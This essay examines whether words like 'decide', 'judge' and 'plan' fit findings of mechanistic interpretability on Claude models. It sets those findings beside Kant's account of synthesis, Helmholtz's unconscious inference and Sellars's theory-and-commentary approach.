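# Do Neural Networks Decide and Judge? Agent-like Vocabulary for Model Internals

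## What the words claim and what is inside a network

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network turns its input into its output. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers until the outputs are right. Since nobody writes the rules the network follows, researchers have to work out what it computes. When they report their findings, they often use words that ordinarily describe people, such as "decide", "judge", "know", "plan" and "intend". This report calls such words agent-like vocabulary. It is an open question whether facts about a network ever meet the conditions for using these words in some stated sense. The difficulty is older than computers. In the eighteenth century, Immanuel Kant used terms drawn from judgment to describe mental work that nobody is aware of doing.

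Two publications from 2025 show the habit. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* is a public summary of two technical papers on the company's Claude models. Its explanation of why Claude sometimes invents facts includes the clause "Once the model has decided that it needs to answer the question". It also describes two parallel paths for computing 36+59, one of which "focuses on precisely determining the last digit of the sum". Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Circuit Tracing*, which sets out the method, write that a model completing an abbreviation "also needs to decide to output an acronym".

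### The parts of a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The network replaces each token with a list of numbers, and the lists pass through a stack of layers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes two main kinds of layer. Attention layers move information from one token's position to another's, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process the information at each position. An activation is the list of numbers the network computes at one layer for one position. A forward pass is one complete run from input to output.

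What comes out of a forward pass is a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, write it as

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁),

the probability of the next token given all the tokens before it. Ameisen and colleagues gave an 18-layer model the words "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", and it put 65% on "basketball". A sampler, which is a short piece of ordinary code outside the network, then picks one token, either by a random draw weighted by the probabilities or by always taking the likeliest. The chosen token joins the text and the network runs again on the longer text.

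This arrangement makes it unclear whether the network "decides" on a word. If the sampler draws at random, a random number determines whether a given run produces "basketball" or another word. One could reply that the network decided when it put most of the probability on one sport, and that the draw only adds noise. That seems fair when the probability is 99%, but less so when it is 65%.

Single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, so researchers usually describe activations in terms of features, which are directions or units in the space of activations that correspond to something a person can name, such as rabbits or harmful requests. Lindsey and colleagues found features by training a second, more readable network to imitate the MLP layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. This second network has 30 million features, about 235 of which are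 active on an average token. A circuit is a set of features and the causal links between them.

People assign the labels, usually after reading text on which a feature is active, and they get some wrong. Labels for arithmetic features are easy to check, because researchers can test a feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Even so, Ameisen and colleagues report that they mislabeled one such feature when they relied on text examples alone. They thought it represented "the sum ends in 5", when it actually represented "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9". They expect labels in vaguer areas, such as refusals, to be worse.

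Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use the word "feature" both for something inside the network, such as a direction in activation space, and for what that thing represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the internal state the vehicle and what it represents the content. A writer who doesn't distinguish them can go from "a direction labelled 'rabbit' is active" to "the model has a rabbit in mind" without noticing that the second statement makes a claim about a mind.

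### Three readings of a verb

The clause about a model that "has decided" to answer rests on a fairly detailed experiment. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku which sport is played by Michael Batkin, a name unknown to the model. They found a group of features, labelled "can't answer", that become active by default on any question to the assistant and push the output toward an apology. When the question is about Michael Jordan instead, features for known names and known answers suppress that group, and Haiku outputs "Basketball". When the researchers switched on the known-answer features for the Batkin question, Haiku named a sport, sometimes chess. Haiku also makes up answers without such intervention. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous one that he did not write, and several of the known-answer features were weakly active.

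Read literally, "decided" means that something could either answer or decline, and settled on one. That is false if neither the model nor any part of it had options in the relevant sense, or if nothing that happened counts as settling. A critic might say that the output simply followed from how familiar the name was, as scales tip toward the heavier pan. But human decisions presumably have mechanisms too, so to refute the literal reading, the critic also needs to say what human decisions have that this case lacks.

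On a functional reading, which is a much weaker claim, "decided" means only that a state between input and output determines whether the model answers or apologizes. The claim is false if researchers change that state and the output doesn't change accordingly. The experiments partly support it. Suppressing the known-answer features in the Jordan case sometimes produced hedging words such as "Hypothetical", as expected on the functional reading. But activating the features for unknown names was not enough to produce a refusal about Jordan, and the interventions needed strengths well above the features' normal values. Lindsey and colleagues infer that they have found only part of the mechanism.

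The verb can also be read figuratively, as a comparison that asserts neither a real decision nor a specific causal role. A comparison isn't false in the way a report is, but it fails if the likeness it relies on is missing. In a related test that asked about a little-known author, the effect of the known-answer features grew steadily as the researchers turned them up. The phrase "once the model has decided" suggests a moment after which the matter is closed, so a reader who took it seriously would have expected a sudden change instead.

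The sum gives a different result because "determine" has two senses. A detective determines who was in the room, but rainfall can also determine the size of the harvest. The second sense needs no agent, so a path through a network can literally determine a digit. Ameisen and colleagues have evidence that it does. When they suppressed the features for the final 6 of 36, Haiku's output changed from 95 to 98, and the tens digit stayed the same. (Suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, where the same logic would suggest 92, and they warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.) "Focuses" is harder to defend as more than a figure of speech, because the path responds to final digits and largely not to size, which doesn't amount to concentrating.

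The acronym sentence describes something even less like a decision. The prompt was "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the output was "DAG", and the researchers found features labelled "in an acronym" that raised the probability of that output. They describe no competing option and no state that settles a question. So "decide" refers to suppression between competing groups of features in Anthropic's public summary and to context that makes an output more likely in the methods paper, and a reader can't tell from the verb which is meant.

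Some uses of these words imply almost nothing about what is inside a network. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review with contributors from many laboratories, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) describe the field's aim as understanding networks' "decision-making processes". They define this understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behavior or achieve other practical goals, such as controlling it. Knowledge of a thermostat's mechanism can be used in the same way, so a thermostat would also have a decision-making process by that standard.

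The literal reading has defenders. In their survey, Millière and Buckner describe a range of views about beliefs and desires in language models. At one end, sceptics call such talk a category error, and a milder group accepts it as a useful fiction. At the other end are the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who argue roughly as follows. People reliably recognise when someone has answered a question, and they recognise the same act in language models, so they are entitled to say that the models answer. Answering makes sense as an act only against a background of beliefs and intentions, so people are entitled to attribute those to the models too. A sceptic will want to reject the first step, by denying that a practice that is reliable among humans stays reliable for machines trained on human text.

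### Judging, deciding and intending

To judge, in the sense used here, is to actively take something to be true. For example, a nurse reads a thermometer, looks at the child and concludes that he has a fever. Her judgment can be mistaken, and she has a reason to withdraw it if the thermometer turns out to be broken.

Judging differs from stored belief. The same nurse believes that normal body temperature is about 37°C even while she is asleep and not judging anything. Judging also differs from supposing. She may say to a colleague, "Suppose it's meningitis; then we'd expect a stiff neck", and reason from that thought without taking it to be true. Merely representing something requires even less, since she has to grasp the thought that the child has a fever just to ask whether he has one.

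Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the symptoms of a pregnant woman, and features for preeclampsia (a dangerous condition marked by high blood pressure) became active although the word appeared nowhere in the prompt. Features for disorders of the bile system, a competing explanation, also became active. The researchers sensibly hedge by describing the model as "thinking about" preeclampsia "in one way or another". When the preeclampsia features are active, the model could be judging that the patient has the condition, supposing that she does, or merely representing the condition. Since features for both diagnoses were active, activity alone is poor evidence that the model has settled on one.

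Deciding is settling which of several open options to pursue. A woman with job offers in Leeds and Cardiff thinks it over and accepts Leeds, which closes the question unless something reopens it. She could have judged that Leeds was the better job without deciding to take it. In English, this distinction between judging and deciding is easy to miss because people also say "decide that" when they mean reaching a verdict. In Anthropic's clause, a model "has decided that it needs to answer". Grammatically, this means the model has judged that it has a need, but the context calls for a choice about what to do.

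To intend something is to be committed to bringing it about, in a way that guides later steps. A man who intends to catch the 6.40 train sets an alarm, turns down a late dinner and takes a taxi if he oversleeps. Merely expecting to be on that train would not lead him to do any of this. An intention is a state that can last for years, and it often begins with a decision, which is an event.

Anthropic's report that "Claude plans ahead" when it writes rhyming verse describes the closest match to this vocabulary. Features for "rabbit" are active before the second line of a couplet begins, and when they are suppressed, the line ends in "habit" instead. As with the man planning to catch his train, an early state shapes what happens later. But the man would also take a taxi if his alarm failed. Showing that the network's early state has this and other properties of a plan takes more evidence than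 its timing.

### The subject of the verb

Whether a verb fits also depends on its subject, and philosophers distinguish two levels of description. A personal-level description is about what the whole person does, such as Maria recognising her brother across the street. A subpersonal description is about what goes on in her parts, such as cells in her visual system responding to edges. Both can be true at once, but a verb that fits one level may not fit the other. The cells don't recognise her brother, and Maria doesn't detect edges in any sense she would acknowledge, since she is unaware of them.

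Applied to a language model, "personal" refers to the whole system and does not imply that the system is a person. Here too, a description at the personal level can differ from what the parts do. When Haiku was asked how it had added 36 and 59, its answer described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. Lindsey and colleagues found that its circuits instead made a rough estimate of the total and, in parallel, computed the last digit separately.

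Theories of reasoning differ in the same way. Millière and Buckner cite Paul Boghossian's condition that a person who infers must take her premises to support her conclusion, which applies to a whole thinker. They contrast this with Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum's "bare inferential transition", a rule-governed step between sentence-like representations that can happen subpersonally, without anyone taking the premises to support the conclusion. "The network infers" could therefore be true in Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's sense even if it is false in Boghossian's.

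The subject of a sentence about language models can be any of at least five things, and the Anthropic papers contain agent-like wording for all of them.

| Subject | What it is | Agent-like wording |
|---|---|---|
| A unit or feature | One neuron, or one direction in activation space | Features for "4 + 5" "drive an impulse" to say 9 (Lindsey and colleagues) |
| A circuit | Linked features that together produce an effect | One pathway is "outvoted" by another (Lindsey and colleagues) |
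| A forward pass | The computation behind one set of probabilities | Reasoning steps "in its head" (Lindsey and colleagues) |
| The whole model | The trained network, used over many passes | "Claude plans ahead" (Anthropic) |
| The character | The assistant whose lines the model produces | The Assistant "questions the premise" of a request (Lindsey and colleagues) |

Whether a sentence is true can depend on whether it describes the network or the assistant character. When Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", with no conversation around it, the model continued with "pickleball". When they asked the assistant the same thing as a question, it apologized and named no sport. So "it declines to guess" is a fair description of the character, but it is false of the network in general.

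Smaller subjects bring a further difficulty, which is that they may not be there to be found. Sharkey and colleagues report that neurons, attention heads and layers all make poor natural units. Features have limits as well. Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. There was none, so no single feature could be the one that "decides to say 'during'". Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one correct division into parts in the first place, and suggest that different divisions suit different purposes. If they are right, a claim that some circuit decides depends in part on how a researcher chose to draw the circuit. (Philosophers also dispute whether a part of anything can judge or decide at all.)

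To assess any sentence of this kind, a reader therefore needs to know what the word requires of the thing it describes, and what evidence, from which interpretability method, shows that this particular feature, circuit, forward pass, model or character meets that requirement.

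## How Kant describes unconscious synthesis in the terms of judgment

Kant used terms drawn from judgment to describe synthesis, the unnoticed mental work of combining many representations into one cognition. A representation is any mental state that presents something, such as a sensation of red or the thought of a triangle. Kant gave reasons for his wording, so a reader can check how much of the ordinary meaning he meant to keep. The main text is his *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), large parts of which he rewrote for the second edition in 1787. Scholars cite pages of the first edition with the letter A and pages of the second with B, so A78/B103 is a passage that appears in both.

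### Why the mind has to combine anything

Kant thinks that knowledge needs two abilities. Sensibility is the ability to receive impressions, and it supplies intuitions, by which he means representations that relate directly to a particular thing, as when someone sees this cup. The understanding is the ability to think with concepts, which relate to a thing indirectly, through features it shares with other things. Neither ability can replace the other, and Kant writes that "intuitions without concepts are blind" (A51/B75).

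A person who picks up an orange sees a patch of colour, feels roundness and weight, and notices a smell. Something has to connect these as properties of one thing. In the first edition, Kant argues that there would be no knowledge if each representation stood apart from the others, because knowledge is a whole made of representations that the mind has compared and connected (A97). In the second edition, he adds that this connection can't come from objects through the senses, as the colour and weight do, because combining is something the subject does (B129–130).

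In *Synthesis, Schmimagination and Regress*, Schulting (2023) answers, on Kant's behalf, the objection that sensory material might arrive already combined, as a photograph arrives with its parts in place. Suppose that representations A, B and C arrive together with their own unity, D. Then D is a fourth item, and something still has to relate it to the other three. Now suppose that E, F and G also arrive with a unity, H. Combining the two groups requires a further unity, K. If unity can only arrive with the material, each group must already contain a unity for every other group it could join. Even then, nothing would combine all these unities into one.

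This counts against the idea that unity is an extra item on the list, but an arrangement can unite items without being one of them, as the notes of a chord sound together without a further note to join them. Schulting grants something like this when he allows that sensory material may be complex in itself. But on his account the material can't show its own complexity, and for that someone has to grasp the parts as parts of one thing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant* makes a similar point with an example from the psychologist William James. If twelve men stand in a row and each thinks hard about a different word of a twelve-word sentence, none of them is conscious of the whole sentence. So the argument supports the fairly narrow conclusion that representing the parts of an experience as belonging together takes an act, though the parts may already come in some order.

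### Counting four strokes

In the first edition, Kant divides synthesis into apprehension, reproduction and recognition. His example at A103 is a person who counts units by adding one to another. The units could be four pencil strokes.

Apprehension means running through the impressions and holding them together (A98–100). Kant requires it because he thinks that whatever a representation contains in a single moment is one undivided thing, so a person can represent several strokes as several only by telling apart the moments at which she takes them in. Andrew Brook suggests in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Kant's View of the Mind and Consciousness of Self* that Kant believed people can become conscious of only one new item at a time. That is doubtful for four strokes, which most people can take in at a glance. Brook adds that Kant may also have had positions in space in mind,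 which would help because the strokes lie side by side.

Reproduction keeps the earlier strokes available when the counter reaches the later ones (A100–102). Kant's examples are drawing a line in thought and thinking of the time from one noon to the next. If the first parts of the line dropped out of mind as the later parts came in, nobody could think of the whole line. He also connects reproduction with association, the habit by which one representation brings another to mind, and points out that such habits depend on a regular world. If cinnabar, a heavy red mineral, were sometimes black and sometimes light, seeing red would never bring it to mind. Brook distinguishes reproduction from memory because one representation can lead to another without consciousness, and without anyone recognising that the two are connected.

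After apprehension and reproduction, the counter has four strokes before her mind. But if she has forgotten that she was adding them to one another, she has only a new picture with four marks in it and doesn't know that a total is building up. To count, she also needs what Kant calls recognition. She has to recognise that what she is thinking now continues what she was thinking a moment ago, and bring the strokes under a concept, which for Kant works as a rule for combining them. Patricia Kitcher, in *Arguing for Apperception*, compares the counter with an ox, which could have an image of four strokes but could not recognise them as four.

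Kant holds that apprehension and reproduction can't occur without each other (A102), so they aren't separate stages. Schulting warns more broadly against treating any of the conditions of experience as steps in a psychological process. On his reading, Kant isolates them by analysis, much as someone might list the requirements for a valid contract without claiming that the parties meet them in that order.

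In the counting example, the counter ends up taking it to be true that there are four strokes, which is judging in this report's sense. The example doesn't show whether she was also judging when she kept the second stroke in mind as she moved on to the third.

### The two passages on which the wording turns

At A78/B103, Kant calls synthesis "a blind but indispensable function of the soul", of which people are "scarcely ever conscious". In this passage he assigns it to the imagination, which he thinks forms images in perception as well as in daydreams. The understanding has the separate task of bringing the synthesis to concepts, and only this yields knowledge in the proper sense. This wording suggests that combining is distinct from judging. The word "blind" supports this reading, since Kant also uses it for intuitions that lack concepts.

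But Kant didn't separate the two jobs so sharply. Schulting reports that Kant replaced "soul" with "understanding" in his own copy of the book, although the printed second edition still has "soul". In the second edition, Kant also writes that all combination, "be we conscious of it or not", is an act of the understanding (B130). He had already described the understanding as a faculty of judgment (A69/B94). So in the later text, the faculty that combines without our noticing is also the one that judges, though this doesn't make everything it does a judgment.

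In the other passage, a page after the first (A79/B104), Kant writes that "the same function which gives unity to the various representations in a judgment" also unifies the synthesis of representations in an intuition. How much he is claiming depends on the word "function", which he had defined as the unity of the act that brings various representations under a common one (A68/B93). In the judgment "all bodies are divisible", for instance, the concept of the divisible brings together many things, including bodies. So a judgment and an intuition share a way of unifying many things.

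This is a weaker claim than saying that synthesis is judging. A dictionary and a class register are both in alphabetical order, but the register isn't a dictionary. Kant makes a somewhat stronger claim in his next sentence, that the same understanding works "through the same operations" in both cases. But he says these operations produce the logical form of a judgment when applied to concepts, and what he calls a transcendental content when applied to the material of intuition. This content is roughly the relation of that material to an object.

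One of Kant's examples shows what the shared function does (B128–129). Logic lets a speaker say either "all bodies are divisible" or "something divisible is a body", so it doesn't settle which concept is the subject. The categories are Kant's twelve most basic concepts, such as substance and cause, which he draws from a matching list of twelve forms of judgment. When the concept of body falls under the category of substance, anyone who perceives a body has to treat it as the thing that has properties, never as a property of something else. Someone who sees an orange as a thing with a colour therefore relies on the same division into thing and property as someone who judges that the orange is ripe, but it doesn't follow that the first person has judged anything.

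Kant comes closest to equating synthesis with judgment at B143. There he says that the act by which the understanding brings given representations, whether intuitions or concepts, under one self-consciousness is "the logical function of judgment". If synthesis is that act, it is an exercise of the function of judgment.

Whether synthesis is also judging depends on what counts as a judgment, and Kant uses the term more broadly than this report does. He does tie judgment to a claim about objects. "If I support a body, I feel an impression of weight" reports only how two of the speaker's own states go together, while "the body is heavy" connects body and weight in the object, whatever state the speaker is in (B142). But he also counts as judgments some thoughts that nobody puts forward as true. Someone who says "if there is a perfect justice, the obstinately wicked are punished" asserts the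 connection between the two propositions but leaves open whether there is any perfect justice (A73–75/B98–100). Kant calls the part left open a problematic judgment and reserves "assertoric" for a judgment that takes something to be true, such as the nurse's conclusion that a child has a fever. Kant does not say in A79 or B143 that synthesis involves asserting anything, so even a reader who accepts that synthesis has the form of a judgment can deny that anyone judges in carrying it out.

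### How interpreters divide

Béatrice Longuenesse gives judgment the largest role. In *Kant and the Capacity to Judge* (1998), she reads synthesis as an exercise of that capacity, in which the imagination combines sensory material so that the person can then bring it under concepts and judge. Similarly, a clerk who files letters by date is preparing to answer questions about dates before he answers any. Kant's descriptions of the understanding at A69 and of the shared function at A79 support this reading, as does B143. It also explains why Kant thought he could find the basic concepts of experience by listing the forms of judgment.

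Kitcher finds these analyses extremely useful but thinks they take self-consciousness out of its central place. She points out that Kant's definitions of judgment have a subjective side, since he also defines a judgment as representing how different representations belong to one consciousness. She therefore explains judgment through self-consciousness, reversing Longuenesse's order of explanation.

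On a different reading, synthesis is cognitive processing under rules. In *Kant's Transcendental Psychology* (1990), Kitcher argues that synthesis makes the content of one mental state depend on the contents of others. When someone counts, for example, her "four" depends on her earlier "one", "two" and "three". Brook similarly takes Kant to view the mind as a set of functions, an idea that later reached cognitive science, and describes synthesis as organising information so that it is useful. This reading fits well with Kant's definition of synthesis at A77/B103 as putting representations together and grasping them in one act of knowledge.

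Brook also uses the word "judgment" for only some kinds of synthesis. He calls recognition an act of judgment because the mind has to find out how the things it represents are connected. Apprehension and reproduction don't seem to him to need concepts, so on his account of the first edition, much of the combining happens without judgment. This division is harder to defend in the second edition, where, as Brook notes, Kant tries to show that representing an object requires all three kinds of synthesis.

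A third group of interpreters, the nonconceptualists, deny that a person needs any synthesis by the understanding to have an intuition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy names Robert Hanna and Lucy Allais among them. Their most direct evidence is Kant's statement at A90–91/B122–123 that intuition "stands in no need whatsoever of the functions of thought". They also cite his remarks on animals, which he thinks have intuitions but no understanding. They further argue that the representation of space can't come from synthesis, because Kant holds that people represent space as a single infinite whole that comes before its parts, whereas synthesis builds wholes out of parts.

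The A90 passage is weaker evidence than it looks, because Kant is describing a difficulty he intends to solve, and by B143 he concludes that the material of any single intuition is subject to the categories. Hanna answers that the passages where Kant makes intuition depend on judgment are about cognition, which demands more than perceiving does. That is plausible for some of the passages, but it requires a firm distinction between cognition and perception that Kant doesn't always draw.

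Schulting accepts only part of the nonconceptualist case. At A99, Kant says that the synthesis of apprehension is aimed directly at intuition. Schulting argues that a synthesis aimed at an intuition can't also first produce it, so the senses supply the intuition and synthesis lets the person grasp it as one thing with many parts. But he thinks the understanding carries out this synthesis, and he rejects the common view that synthesis is a separate operation of the imagination.

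How much unnoticed processing could be called "judgment" depends on which of these readings is right. For the nonconceptualists, much of perception involves no synthesis by the understanding, so the word would not apply to it. Brook would use the word for recognition. Longuenesse connects all synthesis with judging, but as preparation for it.

### The "I think"

Kant calls this self-consciousness apperception, the ability of a thinker to ascribe representations to herself. He writes at B131, "It must be possible for the 'I think' to accompany all my representations". He adds that a representation that the "I think" could not accompany would be nothing to the thinker.

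Kant's requirement is about what a person could think. A woman who drives home while planning dinner stops at a red light without thinking "I see a red light". She meets the requirement if she could think it, and could count that sight as hers along with the plan for dinner. Kant says that representations can be mine "even if I am not conscious of them as such" (B132). He rules out a set of representations that no single thinker could bring together. Without a common consciousness, he writes, I would have a self as many-coloured as the representations I am conscious of (B134).

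Kant allowed for many unconscious representations. In his *Anthropology* of 1798, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he compares the mind to a vast map on which only a few places are lit. The dark areas hold what he calls obscure representations. People are not directly aware of having them, but can infer them from what they can tell apart. For instance, a man may recognise a friend's walk from across a park without knowing which features of it he is relying on.

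Philosophers had disagreed about unconscious representations before Kant, as Kitcher describes in *Kant's Philosophy of the Unconscious* (edited by Giordanetti, Pozzo and Sgarbi, 2012). Leibniz argued that someone who hears the roar of the sea must in some sense perceive the sound of each wave, even though he can't pick any of them out. Locke found it hardly intelligible that anything could be imprinted on a mind that didn't perceive it. Kant agreed with Leibniz that such states exist, and Kitcher argues that on Kant's theory human cognition can only begin with unconscious representations.

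He also thought that representations could have many effects without apperception. In a 1789 letter to his former student Marcus Herz, he imagined himself as an animal whose representations follow one another by association and affect its feelings and desires, though it is unaware of its own existence. He says such an animal wouldn't know anything through these representations, not even what state it was in.

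This leaves open whether a thinker must be conscious of the act of combining, or need only be able to claim its result as her own. Kant's statements don't all agree. At B133, he says that I relate my representations to one identical self only in so far as I combine them and am conscious of the synthesis. A page later, he says that to think of the representations as mine is to think that I unite them, or at least can, and that this thought "is not itself the consciousness of the synthesis". In the first edition, he allows that the consciousness may be faint, so that people notice it in the effect of the act and not in the act itself (A103–104). Together with "scarcely ever conscious" at A78, these last two remarks favour the view that only the result has to be open to consciousness. But Brook points to B153, where Kant writes that synthesis, as an act, is conscious to itself. Brook takes this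 to mean that people become aware of an act of representing by doing it, without also having to observe it.

In her later work, Kitcher argues that the combining itself has to be conscious. *Arguing for Apperception* restricts the claim to what she calls rational empirical cognition, in which the thinker knows the reason for what she thinks. Kant grants that an ox can tell its stall from others by the door, but a human being can also recognise that she is telling them apart by the door. Kitcher argues that to know her reason for judging "four", the person counting must treat "one", "two" and "three" as the grounds of her judgment while she is making it. This awareness has to be part of the act of judging, because an inner record made afterwards could show that she had judged "four" but could not make that judgment one based on those grounds.

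Kitcher's argument is convincing for deliberate counting, where someone who has lost track of what she added can't defend her total. It is harder to accept for the person who picks up the orange, because she could hardly say which sensations she combined, or that she combined any. Kitcher can reply that Kant allows the consciousness to be faint, and that her argument isn't meant to cover every kind of cognition. But if Kitcher is right, unconscious combining can't be judging in the full sense, because nobody does it for a reason they recognise, and this makes it harder to use the word "judge" for processing that no one is aware of.

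### Strawson's objection

P. F. Strawson thought the theory of synthesis was a mistake. In *The Bounds of Sense* (1966), he called it an essay in "the imaginary subject of transcendental psychology", where "subject" means a field of study. He objected that nothing could count as evidence for it. On Kant's account, synthesis makes experience possible, so nobody can learn from experience that it takes place. Strawson wanted to keep Kant's arguments about what any experience must be like and drop the account of how the mind produces it. Kant himself says in the preface to the first edition that his inquiry into the faculties behind the understanding is important but not essential to his main purpose (Axvii), which gives Strawson's approach some support.

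Kitcher's 1990 book was largely a defence of the field that Strawson had dismissed. She argued that transcendental psychology is task analysis, a way of working out what any mind must be able to do to succeed at something people plainly succeed at. For example, we don't need to look inside a bookkeeper's head to know that he has to keep track of the running total if he adds up a column of figures one by one.

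A related reply draws on Brook, who sees inference to the best explanation as the core of Kant's method. This means positing unobservable mechanisms to explain what people can observe. He takes intuitions to be rather like the theoretical entities of a science. If positing such things is legitimate in experimental psychology, it is hard to see why it should be illegitimate in Kant.

Both replies seem enough to defend synthesis as a hypothesis. Kant wanted more, as Brook acknowledges, because he thought his arguments established necessary truths about the mind. The replies also leave open what to call the process. The bookkeeper's task requires something to hold the total so far, but a pencil mark in the margin would be enough, so holding the total doesn't require the ability to judge.

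Schulting could avoid the objection by denying that synthesis is a psychological process for which one could ask for evidence. Kant's constant use of the word "act" would then be hard to understand, since acts ordinarily happen at some time and someone performs them.

### What the borrowed words commit Kant to

In using the vocabulary of judgment, Kant commits himself to the claim that synthesis follows rules, and a rule in his sense sets a standard for getting things right. Anyone who applies the concept of body has to represent the thing as extended in space (A106), and someone who left that out would be getting the concept wrong. In association, representations also influence one another in regular ways, but there is no such standard. Someone who only ever had chicken soup when he was ill may think of illness whenever he smells it, but he would make no mistake if he thought of lunch instead.

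Kant's definition of synthesis also includes grasping the many representations as one. This excludes a case that Schulting points out, in which a person connects A with B, then B with C, then C with D, but never has all four together.

Activity is the most demanding commitment. Kant calls combination an act of the subject's self-activity, which only the subject can carry out (B130). So a person must do the combining herself, rather than merely have it happen inside her. This is hard to reconcile with a "blind" function that she almost never notices. The dispute over how conscious the combining has to be is partly about whether such a function can still be her own act.

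Finally, the thinker must be able to ascribe the combined representations to herself, even if she never does. The animal in the letter to Herz doesn't meet this condition. Its representations are orderly and affect what it wants, but that isn't enough for Kant to credit it with any cognition.

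## Can an unconscious process or a part of a system judge?

In ordinary English, a person judges, and is usually aware of doing so. A researcher who writes that a circuit "judges" departs from this usage in two ways, by applying the verb to a process that nobody is aware of and to a part of something larger. These departures need separate defences, since each can occur alone. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), the philosopher John Searle describes a man who crawls around on the floor because a hypnotist told him to, and who explains that he may have lost his watch there. Searle thinks the man literally but unconsciously intends to crawl, and this intention belongs to the whole man. By contrast, someone who believes that each half of a surgically divided brain has its own consciousness attributes conscious thoughts to a part.

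### Helmholtz's unconscious inferences

The physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz held in the third part of his *Treatise on Physiological Optics* (1867) that what people see depends on inferences they don't notice making. This is the best-known account of inference without awareness.

Suppose that a child one metre tall stands five metres from an observer, and that a door two metres high is ten metres away. The visual angle of an object, which is the angle it takes up at the eye, depends on its size S and its distance D:

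θ = 2 arctan(S / 2D)

This gives about 11.4° for both the child and the door. The door still looks bigger, so something besides the angle must contribute. Hatfield (2001), in *Perception as Unconscious Inference*, finds the standard answer as early as Ptolemy, who held that people also take distance into account. Around 1030, Alhazen added that the faculty of judgment combines angle and distance so quickly, and from such long habit, that nobody notices. Helmholtz agreed that the observer infers the size, but explained the inference by association. In the observer's past experience, this angle and signs of this distance have together accompanied large objects, so the combination now brings a large object to mind.

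Helmholtz's account keeps many features of conscious inference. The observer uses past cases to infer the probable cause of an effect on the senses, as in any inductive inference. The conclusion is wrong when the usual connection between cause and effect fails. Hatfield adds that Helmholtz thought perception uses the same cognitive mechanisms as everyday and scientific reasoning.

He required neither awareness nor a readiness to give up a conclusion. In his example, the sun seems to go down behind a fixed horizon, although the observer knows that the horizon is what moves. That knowledge doesn't change how the sunset looks, whereas the nurse with the broken thermometer would withdraw her judgment. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives a similar present-day account of vision, in which conscious thought can examine the result of a visual inference but can't influence the processing.

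Helmholtz used the word "inference" more carefully than his followers sometimes do. He compared the observer to an astronomer who works out the positions of stars from how they look at different times, but noted that the astronomer needs to know optics and the observer doesn't. He admitted that people might always doubt how similar the mental activity is in the two cases, but he had no doubt that the results were similar. Similar results alone would support only a functional use of "inference", since an accountant and a pocket calculator also reach the same total.

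For Hatfield, a literal theory must also explain what the premises are, how the perceiver comes to have them, what leads from premises to conclusion, and why reaching a conclusion should make anything look a certain way. The content of the conclusion is especially hard to explain. Some theories of colour vision propose that vision estimates R in the relation L = I × R, where L is the light reaching the eye, I is the light falling on a surface and R is the share of it that the surface reflects at each wavelength. But most people who see a blue cup have no concept of spectral reflectance, so they could hardly judge that the cup has a particular reflectance.

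One solution is to assign the inference to something other than the perceiver. The philosopher D. W. Hamlyn describes Helmholtz's "intellectual processes" as ones that the perceiver carries out, but the psychologists Irvin Rock and Richard Gregory proposed special-purpose inferential mechanisms, which Hatfield describes as isolated from ordinary reasoning and knowledge. So Helmholtz extended the word "inference" to unconscious processes, and some of his successors also extended it to parts of the perceiver.

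### Sellars on models and their commentaries

Scientists often describe something unfamiliar by comparing it with something familiar. In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars used this practice to explain talk about thoughts. He imagined ancestors who could talk about public objects and behaviour, and about what one another's words meant, but had no words for thoughts. One of them, Jones, notices that the others act intelligently even when silent. To explain this, he proposes that speech is the last stage of a process that begins inside the speaker, and he calls the earlier stages "inner speech". On his theory, when a hungry man says "Here is an edible object" and eats, the inner counterpart of the sentence causes him to eat, not the spoken sentence.

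Jones models inner episodes on speech, and Sellars says any such model needs a commentary, which limits the comparison. In his commentary, Jones says that no hidden tongue moves and that inner speech makes no sound. But he keeps the idea that speech is about something, so an inner episode can be about food just as a sentence can. Physicists similarly described a gas as a crowd of tiny moving balls, keeping the balls' mass and motion but not their colour. Sellars thought a commentary limits the comparison "but not precisely nor in all respects".

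Jones later introduces sense impressions on the model of small replicas inside the perceiver, such as a red triangular wafer. The commentary removes almost all of the replica's properties. The impression of a red triangle is neither red nor triangular, but impressions resemble and differ from one another in a pattern like that of the colours and shapes of objects. Sellars warns against modelling impressions on *seeing* a replica rather than on the replica itself. Seeing already involves thought, so the theorist would have put thought into impressions without arguing that it belongs there.

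A theorist who models a visual process on judging takes this risk, because judging is a cognitive act. In the commentary, the theorist therefore has to say which features of judging the process is meant to share. For the door, the theorist might keep the claims that the process reaches a result that can be right or wrong, and that this result depends on distance as the conclusion of a sound inference would. The theorist might drop the claims that anyone weighs the evidence, could cite it, or would change the result if the evidence proved unreliable. The theorist would still have to say whether the process takes anything to be true. One sign that it does would be the result guiding action by default, as the look of a step guides someone's foot. A mere supposition would not do this.

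With such a commentary, theorists can legitimately introduce "unconscious judgment" as a theoretical term, but they still need evidence to determine whether any unconscious judgments exist. Scientists who modelled heat on a fluid also provided a sensible commentary, but the fluid turned out not to exist.

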